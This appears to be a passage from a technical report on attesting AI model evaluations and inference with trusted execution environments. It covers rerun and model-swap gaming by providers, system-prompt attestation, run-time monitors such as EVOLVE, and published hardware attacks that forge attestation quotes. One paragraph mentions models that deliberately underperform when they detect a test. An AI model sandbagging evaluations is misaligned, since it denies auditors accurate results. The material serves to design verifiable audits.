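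Published nonces don't solve the problem, because the company can run the test 20 times with the same nonce. It can also rehearse beforehand on an ordinary machine, which leaves no evidence.

A public log of all runs works better. If the TEE has to log the start of each run before it receives the questions, a start without a result shows that a result is missing. Attestable Audits comes close to this, because the TEE publishes its first quote before it receives the model. However, that quote doesn't identify the model, and a crashed run leaves the same trace as a run whose result somebody suppressed. The auditor would need a rule, such as requiring the company to explain every unfinished run or accept a score of zero for it.

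A secret test gives the auditor more control over the number of runs. Each TEE generates its own key, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for every run, and can count the runs or refuse a second one. This depends on the auditor being independent, because an auditor whom the company pays and who hopes to be hired again may allow extra runs too readily.

These measures apply to repeated tests of one model. The company can also train 20 slightly different models, test them privately on a public benchmark and submit the best one. The attested score is then correct for the submitted model on those questions, but it probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones. The private tests won't appear in a log because they never used the attested program. A fair score requires questions that the company couldn't have used to choose the model.

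### A test of the wrong thing

Attesting a benchmark score doesn't make the benchmark a better test. The summarisation benchmark in the table measures how closely a summary resembles a reference text, so a summary that gets one important number wrong can still score well. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives 25% on average. A model as small as SmolLM-135M probably does little better, in which case a buyer would learn almost nothing about the model from CACTEE's certificate, even though it is accurate.

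A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as one reason current audits can mislead. The hashes prevent a provider from testing one model and serving another, but they don't help here, because a model that recognises a test is the same file in testing and in service. An auditor can make the questions resemble ordinary use as closely as possible. Showing that the test suits its purpose still requires an external certificate, as in Laminator.

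### Checking which model produced an answer

A customer who pays for a large model and gets answers from a smaller one may never notice. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a broker between the customer and the companies that run the models can make this switch. The customer authorises two calls to an expensive model, and the broker charges for that model but sends the calls to a cheaper one. Tinfoil (2026) lists subtler changes, such as a quantised version of the right model or a shorter context window at busy times.

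If the service signs its answers with an attested key, as described earlier, the customer checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the expected one.

What a match proves depends on where the expected hash comes from. Customers can compute the hash of a public model by downloading its weights, but for a closed model they have to get it from the provider or an auditor. If the hash comes from an audit, a match shows that the audited model gave the answer. If it comes only from the provider, a match shows only that the model hasn't changed since the provider supplied the hash. That is still useful, because users often suspect providers of changing models without telling them.

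The serving code also has to ensure that it loads the weights it names. According to Tinfoil's documentation, a machine loads the weights from disk after it boots, so the processor's start-up measurements don't include them. Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap therefore puts the weights on a read-only disk protected with dm-verity. The disk's root hash is in a configuration file whose hash is among the measured boot parameters, so the quote identifies the weights too.

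What a quote proves also depends on which machine it describes. Phala's *Attestation Report* documents a service whose quote contains the caller's nonce and covers the gateway that receives the calls. A gateway running exactly the published code can still forward a query to the wrong model, unless that code requires evidence from the machine that runs the model.

### Retries and randomness

A provider running the right model can still choose which of the model's answers to send. Suppose an insurer's chatbot would approve a customer's claim 95% of the time and otherwise reject it. If the insurer runs the query 20 times, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one rejection. It can then send that rejection with valid evidence, because the model did produce it.

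PAL\*M's expiring nonces limit how long the insurer can keep retrying. In PAL\*M's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, an answer took about 4.5 seconds, so a nonce that lasts one minute leaves time for 13 attempts on one GPU. That still gives the insurer a 49% chance of getting a rejection, and more GPUs would raise that chance. Session attestations don't help, because the insurer can abandon whole conversations.

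The serving code could remove the choice by deriving its random numbers from the customer's nonce:

seed = h(nonce ‖ query)

With the same model, prompt and settings, every attempt then gives almost the same answer. Answers can still differ slightly because a GPU's rounding can depend on which other requests it is processing. The provider must also be unable to vary anything else in the input, such as a date in the hidden instructions.

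Du and colleagues designed TokenProv for billing, but it offers another way to detect discarded answers. A program in a TEE signs a record of each call that includes hashes of the program's state before and after the call, and a separate mechanism stops the provider from returning the program to an earlier state. If the provider threw away an answer, it would leave a gap in the chain of records. An auditor also checks that each call the provider accepted matches exactly one entry on the bill, which reveals calls charged twice or left out.

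In tests with five models, TokenProv ran at 94 to 107% of the speed of an unprotected service, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. Those speeds are for receipts that the provider signs itself, so they don't show how fast the TEE version runs.

### Hidden instructions and filters

A model's hash doesn't cover the system prompt, the hidden instructions that many services put before a customer's query. The Trusted Model Environment, the system that Duddu and He built, includes that prompt in its evidence. Duddu and He designed it for people who want to compute something together from private data. For example, a hospital holds a patient's notes, and a doctor elsewhere wants to ask a question about them without seeing the notes. The evidence for each answer combines five things:

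- the hash of the model, including any adapter
- the hash of each private input
- the system prompt
- the answer
- a nonce from the verifier

The system prompt can stay secret. Its owner publishes a hash of it in advance, and verifiers check that the evidence contains the same hash. The customer learns that the provider used the prompt with that hash for this answer, but not what the prompt contains. A prompt that tells the model to recommend the provider's own products would pass this check without the customer seeing the instruction. An auditor who has read the prompt could certify its hash.

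In Duddu and He's system, a second model checks every answer for private information, and a third step rewrites any answers that model flags. The TEE also signs evidence for each of these steps. A customer can therefore verify that the check ran and what it concluded, but this doesn't prove that no private information leaked.

Experiments are needed to show how well the filter works. In one application, attackers who could tailor their queries got private details from the unprotected models in 57 to 100% of answers. With extra training and the filter, the share of answers that repeated such details word for word fell to about 1%, or 1 to 3% if paraphrases and hints are counted. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the filter and as the judge of what the filter had missed. The 1 to 3% figure may therefore be too low, because a hint that Qwen3-8B doesn't recognise would escape both.

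The protection also changes the model. In that application, accuracy on general knowledge tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points, so a score attested for the original model doesn't apply to the protected one.

### An audit of individual decisions

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies these ideas to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret, because applicants who knew it would tailor their proposals to it. Applicants and courts want proof that the agency applied the same rubric to everyone.

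When the agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed list of hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt and software. For each proposal, it then follows these steps:

1. It hashes the file the applicant submitted.
2. It converts the file to plain text, removing metadata and invisible characters, and records anything suspicious, such as a hidden instruction to assign the maximum score.
3. It hashes the cleaned text and passes it to a TEE, which checks that hash.
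4. The model in the TEE scores the proposal.
5. The TEE signs the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full input and the output, together with its own measurements and a timestamp from an outside authority.

An appeal board can check this record against the published list. A human panel makes the final decision.

Most usefully, the record proves equal treatment. Two applicants who can't see the rubric can still prove that the agency scored them both with the same one. Bicakci stresses that this doesn't make the rubric fair or the model unbiased.

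The process around the TEE has weaknesses. Cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so if the agency drops a paragraph at that step, the TEE will score the shortened text and sign a valid record. The appeal board can detect this only by repeating the cleaning on the original file. The record doesn't show how many times the agency scored the proposal, so the agency could repeat the run until it got a score it liked. The agency also maintains the list of approved hashes, and Bicakci would prefer an independent body to do this. The paper presents a design without any measurements.

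### What commercial services attest

Companies that sell confidential inference mostly promise that nobody else can read the customer's data. Verifying this requires evidence about the serving code, which could copy queries to another machine, but not necessarily about the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a small program in a TEE that decrypts a model and runs it. The program should be generic enough to work for many models, so a measurement of it can't show which model it loaded. The paper treats letting customers verify the program as optional, and notes that customers who can't do so have to trust the model's owner.

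In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a key server checks the evidence and releases the decryption keys only to a machine that runs the approved program. Anthropic describes the work as early research and is also exploring key servers run by outside parties. For now, the design also relies on cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the customer runs a small proxy program that checks the service before sending any data. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a fresh nonce and examines the evidence itself, though it uses NVIDIA's service for the GPU evidence. On Intel machines, Intel examines the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. Each answer comes with a certificate for the environment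 that produced it.

The measurements listed in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* cover the firmware, the operating system, the serving software and the GPU, but include no separate hash of the weights. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. If that is right, a customer could detect an unapproved model swap. But the customer has no hash of the weights to compare with a public model or an audit report, so the measurements are better evidence that Cohere approved the setup than that the model is the one the customer tested.

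Cohere publishes the list of approved measurements itself, so customers need the source code to check what software those measurements represent. Its documentation describes the code as open source and reproducible, but Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* on launch day that Cohere still planned to release the full serving stack. Some components from the hardware and cloud companies will stay closed even after that release, according to Cohere's *Security Model*.

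The evidence a customer can use in a later complaint to a regulator depends on whether the machine is Intel or AMD. Intel signs the token for an Intel machine. On an AMD machine, the customer's own proxy signs the result with its own key, so a regulator would want the original hardware evidence instead.

Microsoft's service on Azure seems to go further than Cohere's. Bicakci describes a language model running in a confidential virtual machine under a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A customer could then verify the hidden system prompt as well as the model, at least by version.

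| System | Attests the serving code | Identifies the weights | Attests a property of the model | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design | Only the program that loads and runs the model | No | No | A key server, with customers as an option |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Yes | Indirectly, through the approved setup | No | The customer's proxy |
| Azure, as Bicakci describes it | Yes | By approved version | No | Anyone who checks the public policy |
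| Tinfoil's Modelwrap | Yes | Yes, by the hash of a disk image | No | The customer's software |
| Attestable Audits, prototype | Yes | Yes, by the hash of the model | Yes, the audit result | Any user, with the public log |

All of these services also need some protection after start-up. Koirala, Vuong and colleagues (2026) note in *Vordr* that end users of such a service usually have to trust its operator not to modify the software once it is running.

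None of the commercial services in the table connects an answer to a test score. Tinfoil has most of what it would need, since it can identify the weights and has worked on attested evaluations. The evidence for the answer and for the score would also have to identify the model in the same way. Modelwrap uses the top hash of a disk image, while an audit like Schnabl and colleagues' uses a hash of the model, so a binding attestation like the one PAL\*M uses for datasets would have to link the two hashes.

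## Detecting interference after launch

A quote identifies the software that a trust domain loaded. To rely on the signed score, the regulator also has to assume that this software was still behaving as reviewed when it produced the score. The TDX registers can't confirm this, because they don't change when an attacker exploits a bug to overwrite memory.

An attacker who gets into the trust domain could alter the model's weights in memory after the measurer has hashed them during loading. An attacker could also target the router in a service that keeps several models on one machine and picks one for each request. If the attacker can influence the router, a customer who asked for the large model may get the small model's answer, although the code and both model files are intact. A flaw in a machine learning library can give an attacker the necessary access. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage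 for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* cites recent vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, as well as a common model format that lets a file run code when a program loads it.

In the running example, the attacker could be the company itself. It can't write into the trust domain from outside, but it supplies the model file and the dataset that the reviewed program reads. If it knows of an unpatched bug in the library that loads them, it could prepare a file that takes over the program. The quote would then contain the expected measurements, along with whatever hashes and score the company chose.

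### Proof of execution

A proof of execution is evidence that a given operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, defined it for microcontrollers, the simple chips in sensors and medical devices. Ordinary attestation can show that a thermometer has the right program in memory, but not that the program ever ran or that a particular reading came from it. A proof of execution has to establish two things:

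1. The device ran the requested operation after the verifier asked for it.
2. Only that run of the operation affected the output that the device reports.

The design adds a small circuit to the chip. The circuit monitors which instruction is running and which memory addresses change, and controls a one-bit flag that no software can write. The flag becomes 1 when the program starts at its first instruction. It drops to 0 if an interrupt occurs, if execution leaves the program early, or if anything alters the code or the output before the chip measures them. The chip then uses a secret key to compute a checksum over the verifier's challenge, the code, the output and the flag.

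The proof doesn't cover bugs in the program. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave the verifier, who knows the code, to look for them beforehand. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that the design therefore doesn't protect by default against attacks that divert the program's execution.

Server processors have no such circuit. In a CVM, a single hardware boundary encloses the models, their libraries, the operating system and any program meant to watch over them. Giving each model its own CVM would separate the models, but a service would then need one virtual machine for every operation. The operating system can't safely keep the flag either, because an attacker may have taken it over. AMD's processors offer several privilege levels inside a CVM, but Intel TDX doesn't.

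### How EVOLVE works

In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield, Maiyya and Asokan present EVOLVE, a system that does the circuit's job in software. The developer compiles the application with an extra pass in LLVM, a compiler framework. The pass replaces each write to memory with a call to a monitor, except for writes to local variables on the stack. It also sends indirect calls through the monitor. An indirect call looks up the address of the function to run, so an attacker who corrupts that address can redirect the program.

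The monitor is part of the trust domain's virtual firmware, and the launch measurements cover the monitor and the application. The application runs directly on the firmware, without an operating system, and each part of it has a fixed range of addresses called a section. There are separate sections for the input, the output, the flags, the monitor and each model, and a shared section for library code that several models use.

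Four flags record what happened, and only the monitor can write them:

| Flag | Starts at | Changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | The monitor accepts a request and starts the model (becomes 1) |
| Finish | 0 | The model returns (becomes 1) |
| Writes | 1 | The application tries to write to the input, the flags or the monitor, or code outside the requested model writes to the output (becomes 0) |
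| Calls | 1 | An indirect call targets another model, a library not in use by the requested model, or a forbidden address in the firmware (becomes 0) |

The monitor identifies which code is writing by looking up the section that contains the call's return address. Library code is shared, so a write from its section could be on behalf of any model. The monitor therefore binds that section to the requested model for the duration of each request and treats the library's writes as that model's own.

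### A request with and without a violation

Suppose a service holds a small model and a large model that share a library, and a customer asks for the large one.

1. The customer sends the number of the large model, the input and a random challenge.
2. The monitor stores the input, confirms that the model exists, binds the library to it and sets the begin flag to 1.
3. The large model runs. Each write goes through the monitor, which allows the library to write the prediction to the output section.
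4. The model returns. The monitor sets the finish flag to 1 and releases the library.
5. The monitor puts the input, the output, the flags and the challenge in the report field, and the hardware produces a quote.

All four flags are now 1. The customer checks the signature, the measurements and the challenge, and accepts the answer. A language model's prompt and answer would have to go into the report field as hashes.

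Suppose a bug lets an attacker corrupt the address of a function that the large model is about to call, so that the program jumps into the small model. The monitor detects that the target is in the wrong section and sets the calls flag to 0, but lets the call proceed. The small model's code then tries to write a prediction to the output section, and the monitor sets the writes flag to 0. The monitor blocks this write according to the paper's main text, but allows it in the appendix's protocol. Either way, if the large model still returns normally, the flags are 1, 1, 0, 0, and the customer rejects the answer even though the quote's signature is valid.

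The published policy doesn't protect the weights, however. If an attacker made the large model's code overwrite its own weights, or pointed the library at the small model's weights, all four flags could stay at 1. The prototype compiles the weights into the application, where the compiler may be able to place them in read-only memory. But a language model usually loads its weights into ordinary memory at run time, so EVOLVE would need another protected section, which the monitor closes to writes once the program has hashed the weights.

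### What the tests and proofs cover

The researchers tested EVOLVE in a trust domain with 2 GB of memory, on the same model of Intel processor as in the Laminator and PAL\*M tests. They used forests of 2 to 246 decision trees that vote on the answer, and multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks. They trained a small and a large version of each on five standard datasets, with subjects ranging from breast tumours to spoken letters. The table compares running and build times with those of the same application without EVOLVE.

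| | Decision trees | Multi-layer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request, average | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |
| Running the model only | 1.50 to 2.78 times, with no clear difference for the two largest | 1.19 to 6.95 times |
| Building the application | 1.15 to 1.17 times | 1.17 to 1.18 times |

The average for decision trees is low partly because the trees are fast. Getting a report from the TDX module adds about 21 microseconds to each request, whereas most of the forests produce an answer in only a few microseconds. For the neural networks, the slowdown depends on how much arithmetic they do between writes, since each monitored write takes about half a microsecond. The larger network for spoken letters does a lot of arithmetic, so its requests take only 1.31 times as long, although its absolute increase of 1.9 milliseconds is the largest.

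Those 21 microseconds do not appear to include the quoting enclave's signature. Laminator took 17 to 32 milliseconds to produce a signed quote, so a customer who waits for one with every answer would hardly notice EVOLVE's overhead on models this small.

A run takes 3.04 seconds on average, measured from the launch of the trust domain, and EVOLVE changes this by less than 1%. But initialising the trust domain and loading the application take up 2.46 of those seconds. A service does both once and then answers many requests, so the time per request is a better measure of EVOLVE's overhead.

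The researchers wrote the monitor's policy checks in F\*, a programming language that lets a developer specify what a function must do and prove that it does it. One function takes an address *a* and a list of sections, and must return the first section for which

start ≤ *a* < end

or show that no section contains the address. Another accepts a run only if all four flags equal exactly 1, so a corrupted flag with a value of 2 counts as a failure.

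These proofs rule out mistakes such as a section that is one byte too long. They don't cover the compiler pass or the Rust code that collects the addresses and acts on the results. If the pass missed a write, the verified checks would never run on it. The pass skips writes to stack variables because the stack is separate from the protected sections. That reasoning may not hold if a bug lets an index run far past the end of an array on the stack.

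### The distance to a language model

The largest model tested takes up 29 MB, while Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 GB, about 550 times as much. More memory is easy to provide, but a larger model also makes more writes. By a rough estimate, a model with eight billion parameters writes two million intermediate numbers for every token. If each were a separate write, monitoring would add about a second per token. Processor instructions that write 16 numbers at once could reduce this to about 0.06 seconds. That might be acceptable on a CPU, where such models are slow anyway. The researchers suggest llama.cpp, which can run language models on CPUs, as a next step.

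The missing operating system is a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA's drivers need a kernel, and a kernel controls which memory each program uses, so fixed address ranges no longer keep the models apart. Sending the kernel's own writes through the monitor too would be slow. The compiler pass also needs source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for the main components of CUDA. With Python, the machine code that makes each write belongs to the interpreter or a library, so the return address would identify that code but not the script that caused the write.

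### Logs kept by the guest system

A trust domain that runs Linux, as PAL\*M's does, can use a coarser method. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes programs, libraries and configuration files as software opens them or maps them into memory. It adds each hash to a log and extends a register with it, as the firmware does during start-up. On TDX, this can be the last of the four run-time registers, according to *SoK* (2025). The verifier recomputes the register's value from the log and compares it with the value in the quote. The two differ if someone has deleted or changed a log entry.

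A regulator could use this log to find out whether the company loaded an unreviewed script or a different version of PyTorch after launch. But the log covers files, so it wouldn't show that someone altered the weights in memory. The log also depends on the kernel. *The Road to Trust* (2024) points out that IMA assumes a trustworthy guest operating system, and *PDRIMA* (2025) makes the same criticism of later extensions. An attacker who takes over the kernel can't erase earlier entries undetected, but can stop the kernel from adding new ones.

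IMA's overhead depends on how many files the software opens. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz et al., 2025) measured IMA on an AMD-based CVM, where compiling the Linux kernel took about 5% longer with one job and 62% longer with 64 jobs at once. Fine-tuning opens far fewer files, so its overhead would probably be lower, but the paper left machine learning to future work.

Their own system adds small programs to the kernel that record selected events for one customer's workload. A reporting service collects these records, binds them to a fresh hardware report and signs them with a key that the hardware attested earlier. This takes about 12 milliseconds per request. A company could use a similar service to give a regulator the log for one training job without exposing other customers' activity. The verifier still has to trust the kernel.

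In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) move decisions about which files may run as code, and the log of those decisions, out of the kernel. A monitor runs at the most privileged level inside an AMD-based CVM, above the guest operating system. Before the kernel lets a file run as code, the monitor hashes the file's executable parts and checks them against a signed policy. It can block the file, and it logs the decision so that a verifier can check it.

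Mao and Chang assume that the kernel forwards every request to the monitor, so an attacker who controls the kernel might still get around the check. With enforcement on, a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long to start, and a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long. A long training job would mostly face this delay once, at start-up. A more serious problem for machine learning is that PS-UIE blocks code that a program generates in memory, which some machine learning software uses to run faster.

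| Method | Where the monitor runs | What it can detect | Works with full Linux | Detects weights altered in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | Guest kernel | Unexpected files | Yes | No |
| PS-UIE | Privileged level above the guest kernel, on AMD | Unexpected executable files | Yes | No |
| EVOLVE | Virtual firmware | Forbidden writes and indirect calls | No | Not under the published policy |

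For now, a regulator assessing a language model could ask for an IMA log, a small software image and security patches that are applied promptly. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't prove that the reviewed operation produced the output.

### What a GPU version would have to observe

EVOLVE's monitor can't see a GPU's writes to its own memory. *WarpGuard*, mostly by researchers at NVIDIA, identifies what a monitor for CPU and GPU together would have to record about each GPU program, or kernel:

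- **Its code**, because an attacker could change the kernel in the CPU's memory before the GPU receives it.
- **The place in the CPU's program that launched it**, because an attacker could replace one approved kernel with another.
- **Its launch settings**, such as the number of threads, because the wrong number can change the result without any change to the code.
- **The path it took through its code**, because a memory bug can redirect a kernel while it runs.

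A version of EVOLVE for GPUs would also need to identify which kernels wrote to the weights and the output. It would have to check for new code too, because NVIDIA's GPU memory has no setting that prevents a GPU from running data as instructions.

WarpGuard uses control-flow attestation, in which a device logs the path a program takes and a verifier compares it with a map of permitted paths. *GuaranTEE* (2022) applies the same idea to trusted execution environments on processors. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once but groups them in sets of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore needs only one log entry per set, unless the threads in a set take different branches.

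The developers tested WarpGuard on a small embedded board with eight image-processing models. Logging only the start of each function made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and logging every block of instructions made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. Much of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. The developers propose that future GPUs record the execution path in hardware, as some processors already do with less than 5% overhead.

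The prototype isn't designed for a prover who controls the machine. It depends on an uncompromised operating system and drivers, and it keeps its log in GPU memory, where a compromised kernel could overwrite it before the CPU reads it. It also identifies kernels by a non-cryptographic 64-bit hash, so a company might be able to construct a different kernel with the same hash. A person has to compare the recorded launches with the permitted ones. The prototype also doesn't support kernels that PyTorch generates at run time.

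Checking only the launches would produce much less data. At about 180 submissions per token, as in the Blackwell tests, a monitor could probably log every launch of a language model's kernels. Such a log could reveal a substituted kernel, but neither it nor WarpGuard's full trace could reveal altered weights, because a neural network runs largely the same instructions whatever its weights are.

For inference and evaluation, the program could hash the weights in GPU memory again after the run. This would catch a change that the attacker left in place, but not one that the attacker reversed before the second hash. At PAL\*M's speed, the second hash would take about half a minute for Llama-3.1-8B. This check wouldn't work for training, which is supposed to change the weights.

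## Attacks on the hardware, and proof of where a machine stands

The regulator receives EVOLVE's flags, the kernel's logs and PAL\*M's hashes under a signature from the processor, and assumes that only a genuine, uncompromised chip can produce that signature. Researchers showed in 2025 that this assumption fails for Intel servers that an attacker can physically open. Others showed in 2026 that it fails for one generation of AMD servers even if the attacker doesn't open them.

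Chip makers exclude physical attacks from the standard threat model, but in the running example the company that wants the certificate may own the server and can work on it undisturbed for months. If the regulator accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor, the company can forge the quote with a key extracted from one second-hand server, without attacking the machine that trains the model.

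### Leaked data and leaked keys

An attack can break a TEE's confidentiality by revealing the data in it, such as a model's weights or a customer's prompts. If the attack reveals the attestation key, it also breaks integrity, because the attacker can sign statements about computations that never happened.

Duddu and colleagues argue that side channels matter little for a system like Laminator. For the weights and the training data, this is right, because the company already has both. The argument stops holding when the protected memory contains something the company must not have:

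- **The attestation key.** On SGX and TDX, an attacker who can read protected memory can extract this key, as Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out.
- **A service's signing key or the GPU's session keys.** The trust domain's memory holds both.
- **Somebody else's data.** If the company hosts an audit with secret test questions, it could read the questions, train on them and then get a correctly signed score that means very little.

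### Attacks through the host's software

TDXdown (2024) and TDXploit (2025) are attacks on TDX in which a malicious hypervisor runs a trust domain one instruction at a time. TDXdown also counts instructions, and TDXploit observes the processor's cache. The attacker sees patterns of activity rather than the data, but the patterns can reveal a secret if the program's behaviour depends on it. SecurityWeek reported in October 2024 that Intel had responded to TDXdown.

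TDXRay, a later framework, combines four techniques to trace which memory a trust domain uses, down to single cache lines. The researchers also sent their paper to AMD. In its notice *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known, documented and outside what its own confidential virtual machines protect against.

Other attacks change what a CVM does, which is worse for a regulator because the quote can stay valid. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several against AMD's SEV-SNP, including CacheWarp, which returns parts of a virtual machine to an earlier state, and StackWarp, which can divert its execution. AMD has fixed such flaws with updates that raise the version number in the attestation report, so a verifier who requires recent versions can reject unpatched machines.

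BadAML (2025) attacks a virtual machine through the hardware description that the host gives it, which can contain code that the guest's kernel runs. If the launch measurements leave out this description, the host can insert its own code into a CVM whose measurements look normal. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, Intel's virtual firmware records the description in RTMR0 if the operator configures it correctly. A regulator should therefore compare RTMR0 with a reference value too.

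Shen and Qin's own attack is on the attestation key. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version from a secret root seed. Leaving out the separate layers of firmware, the seed for version v is

s_v = h^(255 − v)(root seed)

where the exponent means that the chip applies the hash function h that many times. Firmware that knows the seed for version 10 can hash it once to get the seed for version 9, but it can't work backwards to version 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as if the machine had been updated.

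An attacker who has the root seed can compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Their attacker controls the host and can rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard, which a server's owner can do but a cloud customer can't.

The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details. AMD published a security bulletin on this first step in 2026. Updates don't restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, because the attacker can sign as any later version. Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose require changing the chip or the start-up code AMD builds into it. For now, the simplest precaution for a regulator is to refuse evidence from Milan processors.

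### Attacks on the memory bus

The other attacks that steal keys exploit how server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone who can watch the traffic between the processor and its memory can use these repetitions to work out secrets.

Intel's older enclaves on consumer chips didn't have this weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to the need for more protected memory. So the redesign that made enclaves large enough for a language model also made them easier to attack physically.

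| Attack | Target | Access and equipment | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX on third-generation Xeons | Physical, under $1,000 | Attestation key and forged quotes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX on third-generation Xeons, and SEV-SNP | Physical, under €50 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope, though a setting on newer Xeons helps |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 | Physical, under $1,000 | Attestation key and forged quotes | Out of scope |
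| TEE.fail, 2025 | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical, under $1,000 | Signing keys of a program in a CVM | Out of scope, no fix planned |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware, no equipment | Root seed and forged reports for any version | Bulletin on the first step |

In all three memory attacks, the researchers placed a small device between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. According to the Ritual engineer's post, extracting a key takes under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says that attack requires only limited physical access to the motherboard.

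Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and advised people who rely on a machine to understand how it is physically protected. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position on the newer attack. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

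### Forged quotes and borrowed GPUs

Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning certification key from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification gives. Anyone with this key can certify attestation keys created outside any enclave and sign any SGX or TDX report. According to the Ritual engineer's post, a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at the highest level in one demonstration.

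The company in the running example could therefore write a quote that contains the reference value of the PAL\*M image, the hash of the licensed dataset, the hash of its model and a score of 71%. The quote would pass every check the regulator makes, even if the company had trained the model on other data and never run the test. The Laminator and PAL\*M prototypes both ran on a fifth-generation Xeon, which is one of the affected types.

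If the quote can't be trusted, neither can the evidence for the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as if it came from their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and the checks for NVIDIA's confidential mode still passed.

The attack did not require breaking NVIDIA's signature. In PAL\*M, the reviewed code in the trust domain ensures that the GPU token comes from the GPU that does the computation. With a forged quote, the company could make it appear that this code ran when it didn't, and attach a fresh token from any H100 it has access to.

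The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM, but they didn't extract the key that AMD's Secure Processor uses to sign attestation reports. A company could use their method to sign false answers with a service's attested key, but not to forge the attestation itself.

The chip maker's certificate ties a stolen key to one processor, so a forged quote still identifies the chip the key came from. Most of the defences rely on this limit. A regulator who accepts only certain processors is safe as long as nobody has attacked any of them.

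### Data Center Execution Assurance

An ordinary quote identifies the software and the type of processor but not the building the machine is in. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose adding this information with a method they call Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records and signs measurements of a machine's start-up. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM of every machine in its data centres.

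Simply asking for a TDX quote and a TPM quote would allow a relay attack like the one with GPU tokens. The company could run the trust domain on a server in its own building and forward the TPM request to a machine it rents from a cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues call this a proxy attack, and their protocol is meant to prevent it. For a customer who rents a whole physical server, it works as follows:

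1. As the server starts, the processor measures the hypervisor and the program that provides virtual TPMs, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records have the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half.
3. The trust domain puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier checks both quotes, the nonce, the hash of the key and the cloud provider's certificate. It also checks that the start-up measurements in the two quotes agree.

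The last comparison alone can't identify a machine, since two servers running the same software have the same measurements. The certificate identifies the machine, and the measurements and the key tie the trust domain to that machine. If the company forwards the request to another server, the hash in the TDX quote doesn't match that server's key.

On an ordinary rented CVM, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The customer can't inspect either, so the evidence depends more on the provider's honesty. With a virtual TPM, the whole check takes about 0.6 seconds, which is negligible compared with the length of a training run.

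Rezabek and colleagues prove that the protocol prevents proxy attacks by someone who controls all of the host's software. But the proof assumes that nobody can forge hardware signatures, so it doesn't cover a company that has already extracted a key from one of its own servers. The verifier should also check the processor's identifier against a list of the cloud provider's processors, which Rezabek and colleagues mention as an option.

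The protocol also needs cloud providers to cooperate. Of the five that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google offered both rented CVMs and whole servers with TDX and the necessary TPMs. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google doesn't sign any statement that a particular TDX machine is in one of its data centres, although it was reportedly working on a way to link the two. Microsoft Azure does sign such a statement, but its TDX measurements cover Microsoft's own software layer first, which makes the customer's part harder to verify.

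### When the model provider owns the data centre

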